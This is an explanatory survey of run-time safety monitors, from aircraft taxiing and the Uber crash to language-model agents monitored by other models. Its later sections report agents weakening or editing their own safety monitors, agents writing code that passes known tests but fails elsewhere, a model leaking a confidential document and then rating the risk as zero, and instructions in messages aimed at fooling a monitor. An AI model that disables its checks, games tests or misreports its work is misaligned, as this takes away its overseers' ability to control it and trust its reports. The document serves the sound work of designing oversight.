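The standard's main example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16 fighters, which has no neural network. The unverified actor is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats the system as an example of successful teamwork between people and machines. It also calls run-time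 assurance the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove properties of the neural networks themselves.

### A neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

Darren Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, tested the approach on an aircraft that used a camera to taxi. The work was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Boeing supplied the neural network, TaxiNet. According to a companion study, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the network used images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A hand-written program turned these estimates into steering commands. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

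Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimated the distance from the centreline without using the network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity readings | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS was unavailable or less accurate; also corrected the GPS position |
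| Inertial | Adds up acceleration readings | If neither of the others was available |

The order reflects how quickly errors grow. A hypothetical constant error of 0.05 m/s in sideways velocity would use up the whole 1.5 metres in 30 seconds. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in acceleration would do so in about 17 seconds, because it accumulates first in velocity and then in position. The inertial monitor therefore started from the best recent estimate from one of the other monitors and was useful only for a short time.

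A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the network's training images. It didn't measure the aircraft's position. The system used the monitor's result to decide when to rely on the network again after an intervention.

A program used the monitors' estimates to choose one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The choice depended on both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked, which makes this a Simplex rule with the brakes as the simple controller. Slowing down first avoided some needless stops on the runway. It gave the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to become more certain, and it shortened the stopping distance, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

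The Collins team used formal specifications to generate two critical parts automatically: the one that chose among the monitors and the one that issued the commands. Each came with a proof that it matched its specification.

Cofer and colleagues tested the system with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One had seen only morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, when the light and shadows were different. It steered unsafely on its own, but when the monitors were running, the system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Another network had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon, and the system slowed or stopped the aircraft when it predicted too large an error. They report these as individual runs and give no detection or false-alarm rates.

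The approach also worked on a real aircraft. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports live tests by Boeing with teams from Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and the contractor SGT. When someone obscured the camera or added noise to its picture, the system detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. The system also detected an obstacle and steered around it.

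These results are better evidence about design faults than the Treasure experiment, because the networks were wrong from the start rather than damaged later. But the same project chose the faults and built the monitors, and the faults were large. A network that was slightly wrong, or wrong only in rare conditions, would be a harder test for the monitors. The vision monitor also needs a clear view of the line, so glare or worn paint could cause errors in both the monitor and the network.

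Cofer raises a more basic doubt about whether engineers can always make the monitor and backup simpler than the network. If GPS locates the aircraft accurately enough, engineers could use it for steering and wouldn't need the network. In taxiing, though, the monitor has an easier job. It can be less precise than a steering system as long as it detects large errors, and it may stop the aircraft when it has no good position estimate. For other tasks, such as recognising a person in the road, judging whether the network is right may be as hard as the task itself.

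### From the runway to the air

An aircraft cannot stop after take-off, so the next demonstration needed a backup that could fly. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system for avoiding other aircraft. A neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route. The checker predicted where both routes would take the aircraft and where the other aircraft would go, then chose a route that kept them far enough apart. The demonstrations included moving bad weather and a network that the team had deliberately made defective.

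Cofer and two colleagues also analysed the collision-avoidance network mathematically. They confirmed that it always turned the aircraft away when the two aircraft were dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but found that it did not do so for an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Such an analysis can find a fault before flight, but it was feasible here because the network took only a few numbers as input. Cofer expected networks that process images to remain too complex for the highest levels of assurance.

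*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a different sort of check for images. A network picks out features in the camera image during an approach to land and estimates its uncertainty about each one. The system then checks the features with a method adapted from satellite navigation. A GPS receiver usually has signals from more satellites than it needs to calculate its position, so it can check whether they are all consistent. Similarly, the landing system can check whether the detected features all fit one position of the aircraft. A feature that is out of place by much more than its estimated uncertainty indicates an error.

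This lets the monitor check an image without a second network, but the monitor is less independent than the GPS monitor in the taxiing experiments because the same network supplies both the features and their uncertainties. If that network mistook a parallel taxiway for the runway, the features might all be consistent with one another but in the wrong place.

Boeing has meanwhile returned to taxiing. Boeing (2025) reports demonstrations at a NASA site in California with a single-engine Cessna Caravan, in which the pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls while engineers sent digital commands from a nearby trailer. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the demonstrations covered automated taxiing and runway safety systems based on machine learning. They were part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency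 to work out what regulators should require of safety-related AI, which is still undecided several years after the first monitors stopped a badly trained network.

### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

Crenshaw worked with model cars that drove under an overhead camera in a laboratory and sometimes collided because the vision system located them incorrectly. She rebuilt that system on the Simplex pattern and made it report a confidence level for each position. In trials, it identified the cars' positions correctly at least 99% of the time, and a car stopped if its position was too uncertain.

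On a public road, the monitor also has to share control of the brakes with the actor. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

Uber's system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 20 m/s and more than 100 metres away. The system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By the figures in the braking example, the car had passed the 44-metre point about a second earlier.

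Even then the system did not brake at once, because Uber had programmed a one-second pause to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The pause did reduce false alarms, but it used up nearly all the time left before the collision. When it ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had designed it to sound a warning and slow down gradually in that situation.

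The Volvo had left the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. This was a specialist monitor from a different company, with its own sensors, and it did not depend on Uber's classifications. Uber switched it off whenever its own computer was driving, and gave the NTSB two reasons:

- Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so the two systems were likely to misread each other's signals.
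- The brake unit had no rule for deciding which command to follow if both systems ordered it to brake.

Both were real engineering problems with the connection between actor and monitor, not with the quality of either. ASTM's requirement for a switch with exactly one output addresses the second. Switching off the monitor solved both problems but removed all of its coverage, which left the human operator as the only independent check. The operator was watching a phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact.

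Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, compared with about 39 in the actual crash. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulations covered only one scene and did not measure false alarms on ordinary drives. The results are still strong evidence that the monitor would have helped. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and left Volvo's braking on during automated driving, so it evidently found the obstacles manageable.

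### Two drivers and a guardian

Emergency braking is a sufficient backup when stopping is safe. Stopping on a fast road may not be safe, so a car meant to drive without human supervision needs a second system that can keep driving. But two competent driving systems often choose different actions. If a van has stopped in the lane ahead, one system might plan to pass it while the other plans to wait behind it. Both plans may be safe, so a comparator that treated the difference as a fault would raise a false alarm. Averaging the plans would be worse, because half the steering needed to pass the van might take the car into the van's corner.

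Majority voting can settle a question with two answers, such as whether there is an object ahead, but it can fail when choosing a path, because three systems may propose three different ones. Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses a design called *primary, guardian and fallback* for such decisions. The primary and the fallback independently propose plans. The guardian checks whether the primary's plan is valid but does not drive. If the plan is valid, the car follows it, however different the fallback's plan may be; otherwise, the car follows the fallback's plan.

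The guardian thus turns a choice among many paths into a yes-or-no decision. Working through the possible mistakes shows what the design tolerates:

| Primary's plan | Guardian's judgement | Fallback's plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Right | Either | Safe |
| Safe | Wrong | Safe | Safe |
| Safe | Wrong | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Right | Safe | Safe |
| Unsafe | Right | Unsafe | Unsafe |
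| Unsafe | Wrong | Either | Unsafe |

The car follows an unsafe plan only if at least two of the three are wrong. If each is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3*e*² − 2*e*³, or about 3 in a million when *e* is 1 in 1,000. A majority vote among three programs has the same chance of being wrong.

As with separately written programs, the weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose the guardian also misjudges one in ten of the primary's unsafe plans, perhaps because both misread the same sort of object. The chance of following an unsafe plan is then at least 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times as high. A better fallback doesn't help in those cases, because the car never uses it. Making the guardian differ from the primary is therefore a better use of effort than making the two drivers differ from each other.

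False alarms are less disruptive than with emergency braking, because when the guardian rejects a safe plan, another complete driving system takes over and nobody behind the car has to brake. The designers can therefore set the guardian to reject plans more readily than they could if its only response were to stop. But they need a rule for when the primary may take over again. If the guardian reversed its decision when the car was halfway past the van, the car could switch from a plan to pass to a plan to wait when neither was still possible.

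## Language model agents watched by other models

Mobileye's guardian can check a planned path against distances and speeds, but software agents seldom allow such a calculation. A *language model agent* is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Such an agent may edit a company's code or answer its email for hours without supervision. No formula separates its safe commands from its dangerous ones, since deleting a folder may be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for. Developers often use another language model as the monitor because it can read the same instructions, code and error messages as the agent.

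The monitor may be a copy of the actor, meaning the same model started in a new conversation. It may also be a different general-purpose model, usually from another company, or a specialist monitor, which here means a small model or an ordinary program.

### What the monitor reads and when it can act

A monitor can read the messages between agents, each agent's actions, and the results of those actions. Messages include the agent's account of its work, which may be wrong. A list of actions is more reliable, but every action can be valid while the task as a whole fails. Results, such as test reports, are the most direct evidence, though they arrive after the action.

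Ordinary monitoring software searches a system's logs for unusual patterns. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, explain why this misses many agent failures. For example, a coding agent can finish a program full of bugs without any error appearing in the log. Before a run, the system may misunderstand the task or give parts of it to the wrong agents. During the run, a model may invent a fact, send a tool malformed input or lose an early instruction because its input has a limited length. The system may also stop too soon.

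A monitor that judges a command before the computer executes it can block it, but the agent has to wait. A monitor that judges during the run can pause the agent or return it to an earlier point. A review after the run doesn't delay the agent and can take the finished result into account, but it only helps if somebody can still undo the work.

Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe where a monitor can sit when several agents share a conversation:

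| Position of the monitor | What it reads | Can it block a message? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside one agent | That agent's messages | Yes | Every agent needs its own monitor |
| At a gateway | Everything that passes through | Yes | It can delay all traffic, or stop it by failing |
| Listening on the shared channel | All traffic | No, it can only raise an alarm | It reacts after delivery |

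Like the sentinels of 2000, these monitors do none of the other agents' work, but they evaluate the content of messages instead of polling for agents that have failed. In Gosmar and Dahl's design, Sentinel Agents detect problems and report them to a Coordinator Agent, which decides how to respond. The Coordinator also sets the rules and thresholds, and can cut off a misbehaving agent. A listening Sentinel can observe the whole group and detect patterns that no single agent could, such as two agents working together against the others.

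### The same model in a fresh context

The easiest way for a developer to monitor a coding agent is to ask it, in the same conversation, whether the code it has just written is correct. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models rated the correctness or risk of code changes and computer actions. The same item appeared sometimes as the model's own earlier reply and sometimes in a new conversation as material from the user.

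In the coding test, Khullar and colleagues measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen faulty one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This chance was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. The models mainly overrated faulty code. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 after leaking it.

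The bias did not depend on telling the model who had written the code. In a new conversation, telling the model that it was the author usually changed the average rating by less than half a point. In the coding tests, the bias mostly disappeared when another model's code replaced the earlier reply. A developer who tests a self-monitor on stock examples will therefore overestimate how well it works, because the bias appears mainly when the model judges its own work.

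A new conversation probably helps partly because it removes misleading text. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) gives examples, some from GPT-5.2, in which a mistake in one reply carried over into later ones. This did not happen when the experimenters left the model's earlier replies out of the conversation.

The benefit is smaller in other tests. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the old one. But a single review in the old conversation scored 27.1%, and the new conversation's advantage over it could easily be due to chance. That comparison excludes one run whose records Song could not verify, and the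 advantage would have been statistically significant if the run had been included. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment also provides little evidence about mistakes a model makes and then fails to recognise.

A fresh copy of the agent's model is a better monitor than the agent that has just done the work, but it has the same training and so may have the same wrong ideas.

### How often different models make the same mistake

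A different model helps only if its mistakes differ from the actor's. Counting how often two models agree doesn't settle this, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed a measure called CAPA, which removes the agreement due to chance. For multiple-choice questions with *k* options, the calculation has three steps:

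1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, and add the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, *c*_obs.
2. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. Two independent models of that accuracy, with their errors spread evenly over the wrong options, would have an agreement of *c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*k* − 1).
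3. CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp).

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain of their answers. If they were independent, they would be expected to agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65.3%, of questions. If both are right on 72% of questions and both choose the same wrong answer on another 9%, they agree on 81%, and CAPA is 0.45. If they are wrong on the same questions but always choose different wrong answers, they agree on 72%, and CAPA is 0.19. This difference matters because a monitor whose wrong answer differs from the agent's can at least detect that something is wrong.

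Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity, measured by CAPA. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, one Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%.

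Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both answered a question incorrectly. On the Helm leaderboard, which had results for 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

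Choosing a model from another company reduced this overlap only slightly. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect in Kim and colleagues' regression, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average ones. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared each one only with models from other developers. The most accurate models, which a developer would most like to use as actor and monitor, were therefore also the most likely to share mistakes.

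When language models make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than a single model, as can happen with separately written programs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on each of 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

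These results come from question-answering tests, and monitoring an agent may be easier if bad actions are easier to recognise than good ones are to find. Still, the studies show that different brand names are weak evidence that two models are independent.

### Whether a different model is a better reviewer

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested reviewing directly, with 37 models and nine sets of problems. The reviewing model received a problem and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. Lu and colleagues measured its usefulness by a *verifier gain*:

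gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 60% of problems correctly, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the reviewer accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 22 points over the model alone. If the reviewer accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the gain is only 3 points.

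Models gained least from reviewing their own answers, more from reviewing those of related models, and most from reviewing those of unrelated ones. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers that they or their relatives had produced. One explanation is that they had already checked their work, so a second review by the same model would find little more. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3, a recent family of models, but in only 1% or 2% of those from two older families. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) suggests the same explanation for the odd finding that OpenAI's Codex benefited from reviewing its own draft but Anthropic's Claude did not.

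Later evidence on mixed pairs is favourable but less clear. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers from other companies on the same 150 planted errors. One review by a fresh copy of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh copies of Claude. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the copy. In a small practical example from *Gym-Anything* (2026), the same model and a different one both found the main fault in a set of test tasks, but only the different model found three other problems, including a wrong file location in the instructions.

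The least encouraging result comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026), in which ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed finished code that they and the other models had written. Each model judged 2,180 items, half of them wrong, without knowing who had written them. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. Even the best reviewer's rejection rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code.

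These results seem to contradict the near-perfect 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues measured in a fresh context, probably because the two studies involved different kinds of mistakes. Khullar and colleagues used code that a model had written in one step, whereas Cuadron and Gupta used code that an agent had been able to run and test before declaring it finished. The agent had already removed the mistakes it could easily find, and the remaining ones were hard for every model to detect, regardless of which model had written the code. If this explanation is right, a second general model adds least when the actor already checks its own work carefully.

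### Small monitors built for one job

Gosmar and Dahl tested a specialist monitor on 1,000 invented messages for a travel-planning system. Half were attacks, such as attempts to extract private data, override an agent's instructions or spread false facts. Many of the harmless messages were deliberately difficult, for example because they quoted an attack. The prototype monitor combined four text-matching rules, a check for suspicious patterns of behaviour, and a small language model that gave each message a risk score.

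| Monitor | Attacks detected (of 500) | Harmless messages flagged (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Four rules | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 12B, rules and behaviour check | 419 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B, rules and behaviour check | 276 | 58 |

Adding the other checks to Gemma, a Google model, produced 27 more false alarms and no new detections. The checks did help Qwen, which flagged messages less readily. But much of Qwen's apparent weakness came from a badly chosen threshold. After Gosmar and Dahl adjusted the threshold on half of the messages, Qwen's detection rate on the other half rose from 40% to 69%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%.

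Because the test used equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, it understates how much trouble false alarms would cause in practice. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, Gemma would raise about 136 false alarms for each attack it detected at the same error rates, though ordinary messages would probably trigger false alarms less often than the harmless messages in the test. Gemma also took about nine and a half seconds per message on a laptop, compared with less than a tenth of a millisecond for the rules. That delay is acceptable for a monitor that only listens, but too long for one that blocks messages in a live conversation.

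This test barely exercised the behaviour check because almost every conversation consisted of one message. In a separate test with longer conversations, the check detected 40 of the 50 attacks but also flagged 25 of the 50 harmless conversations. All 25 contained legitimate repeated questions. The check counted repetition without analysing the content, so Gosmar and Dahl recommend using its result as a signal for another monitor rather than as a verdict.

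A monitor can also be a small statistical program that does not read text. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built one for teams of agents that share a task. In one of their games, one agent has a description of a culprit and must identify the person by questioning another agent, which has descriptions of ten suspects. Both agents lose the game if a single accusation is made too hastily.

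Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible word. The monitor reads these probabilities when an agent names a suspect and calculates how uncertain the agent is. If the probabilities for three suspects are 90%, 5% and 5%, their *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty, is 0.57 bits. If all three are equally likely, it is 1.58 bits. Barbi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 210 games. It used such figures and the number of turns to predict whether the team would win. If the predicted chance of winning fell too low, the system restarted the game.

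The monitor's interventions raised the success rate of three language models by 6 to 11 percentage points in the two-agent game and by 4 to 7 points in a version where every agent held some of the facts. The largest gain in any version of this game was 17.4%. In a fishing game, where agents had to avoid exhausting a shared stock, the gain was up to 20%. Because the agents could not put fish back, the monitor could only make them repeat their last discussion.

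False alarms did little harm in these games, since a needless restart added only some extra turns. The method also depends on the agent being uncertain when it is about to fail, because the monitor has little to detect if the agent is confidently wrong. Training requires examples of both success and failure, so Barbi and colleagues left out models that almost never succeeded at the fishing game.

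*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) monitors the whole team of agents instead of one agent's choices. The system records how long each agent works, which tools it uses and what it writes. An *autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns from normal runs to compress these records and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unusual runs poorly, and a large enough error triggers an alarm. Language models, which are slower and more expensive to run, read the log only after an alarm. They identify the type of failure and the agent that caused it, or dismiss the alarm as harmless. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that the system is not designed mainly to check whether the team's final answer is right.

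### Checks that an agent writes for its own program

An agent can write a program that does a job without calling a language model at every step. Such a program is fast, and people can read its rules, but the agent is no longer present when conditions change, so something has to call it back. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested whether agents that write good programs also write good checks for when to call the agent back.

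The main experiments used OpenAI's Codex, and agents based on six other models repeated parts of them. The agents wrote programs for three computer games, for adding and removing servers in an online service, and for compiling a daily report from simulated apps in the AppWorld test suite. They improved each program by running it and correcting its failures. The instructions for some programs also called for checks on the assumptions behind the rules.

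Cao and colleagues then froze the programs and changed their surroundings while keeping the task possible. Most of the changes came from separate sessions that had no access to the programs. Over ten runs, a program failed if it kept less than half its original performance, and a monitor missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs.

They compared the programs' own checks with two simple outside monitors. The *outcome rule* raises an alarm when the number of successes, such as rescues in a game, falls below half of normal. The *general monitor* learns the usual range of many recorded quantities from 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when they leave that range. For the Codex programs with checks, the results were:

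| Task | Failures missed: own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor | Alarms on programs that still worked: own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (game) | 52% | 7% | 5% | 23% | 11% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (game) | 55% | 9% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 58% |
| Online service | 64% | 8% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 89% | not available | 61% | 0% | not available | 40% |
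| Craftax (game) | 0% | 25% | 0% | 32% | 7% | 100% |

The last three columns cover programs that still worked after a change, so any alarms in those columns were needless. The general monitor is good at detecting change but poor at judging whether the change does any harm. When nothing had changed, it raised an alarm in at most 3% of runs in the first three tasks, but on 68% of days in Craftax. The outcome rule is the best of the three wherever a program can observe its own success. In AppWorld, a program can't tell whether its report is correct.

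In the game Seaquest, the player's submarine rescues divers. One program included its own check that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. Cao and colleagues then made the divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never reached another diver, so the check never ran, and the program continued with no rescues and no alarm.

The checks missed failures mainly because they didn't cover the right quantities. When Cao and colleagues added 32 randomly chosen statistics to the Seaquest checks, the share of missed failures fell from 52% to 4%. Asking Codex for broad coverage produced monitors that raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal runs. Explaining the purpose of the checks worked much better. When told that only a failed check would call it back, Codex wrote new Seaquest programs that missed 6% of failures instead of 69%. These programs checked that rescues were still happening.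 In AppWorld, misses fell from 95% to none. Agents based on three open models still missed between 84% and 100% of failures.

The result also bears on whether a monitor must come from a different model. After the Seaquest programs were finished, Cao and colleagues asked the same agent, or a fresh session of the same model, for a separate monitor. This monitor missed 25% of failures and raised false alarms on 8% of working programs. The same model did better when noticing failure was a separate task than when it wrote checks as a by-product of the program.

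The missed failures mattered because the agents could have repaired most of them. When called back with no hint of what had changed, Codex repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, and all 92 such failures in the online service and AppWorld. In a simulated ten-day deployment of Seaquest programs that failed, the programs delivered 35% of their normal value if nothing called the agent back, 46% if their own checks did, and 81% if the general monitor did. With the programs' own checks, an agent that repaired every failure it was called for would have added only one percentage point to the 46%.

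The general monitor's drawback is that it makes extra calls. In the online service, it called the agent in 83% of deployments with a change, harmful or not, compared with 42% for the programs' own checks. It remained the better choice until the loss from a call equaled the value of 3.7 days of normal work.

The percentages are uncertain. The Kangaroo figure is based on 22 failures of six programs, with a 95% interval from 13% to 91%, and five of the changes caused most of the Seaquest failures. The comparison also favours the general monitor, because it had records of normal runs that the programs' own checks lacked and because Cao and colleagues had developed it on Seaquest. But the much simpler outcome rule also did far better than the checks in three of the tasks.

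### Keeping the monitor out of the actor's reach

A monitor can detect a fault only if its code, thresholds and the records it reads are intact, and it can stop the actor only if its stop command still works. An agent that operates a computer often has permission to change files and settings, which may include parts of its monitor. Unlike a random memory fault, an agent can weaken a check deliberately. If a check blocks its task, editing the check may be the quickest way to finish. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring in two recent cases.

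Repeatedly improving a program can also weaken its checks gradually, even if the agent never sets out to weaken them. Cao and colleagues kept a new version of a program only if it did the task better, so nothing rewarded good checks. If alarms had lowered a program's score, versions with weaker checks would have had an advantage.

The simplest protection is to run the monitor under a separate account or on a separate machine and give the actor no permission to change it. Cuadron and Gupta did this in the main part of their study, in which agents worked through 20 consecutive requests on real software projects. The grading program ran in a separate, isolated container and received only the agent's submitted code. It used the original developers' tests, which the agent could not read or edit. The agents also wrote their own tests, but passing those barely reduced the chance of a mistake.

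On their own, the agents completed an average of 51% of these chains of requests. When the outside check sent the words "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair, they completed 59%. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked by 3 to 9 percentage points.

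False alarms did little harm in this setting. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents that correct work had failed, the agents' needless repairs left it working about 98% of the time. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions reduced the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half cancelled most of the check's benefit.

Hiding the tests makes repairs harder. In experiments with two of the models, telling the agent once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of rejecting its code without explanation. But an agent that knows what the monitor tests can write code that passes those tests and fails elsewhere. A developer can reduce this risk by revealing some tests and keeping others hidden for the final check.

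It must still be possible to correct the monitor. Kennedy's agents could rewrite each other's monitoring code because they had to repair it, but this also gave a compromised agent a way to disable its partner. In Gosmar and Dahl's design, only the Coordinator changes the Sentinels' rules, so the working agents do not need that permission. The Coordinator then needs its own protection, because anyone who controls it also controls all the Sentinels.

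Even with separate permissions, an agent can influence a monitor that reads its messages. The messages may contain instructions aimed at the monitor, or simply confuse it. Gosmar and Dahl's prototype limits the damage by accepting only a fixed set of risk scores from its language model. If the model's output does not fit the required format, the prototype treats the message as unresolved rather than harmless.
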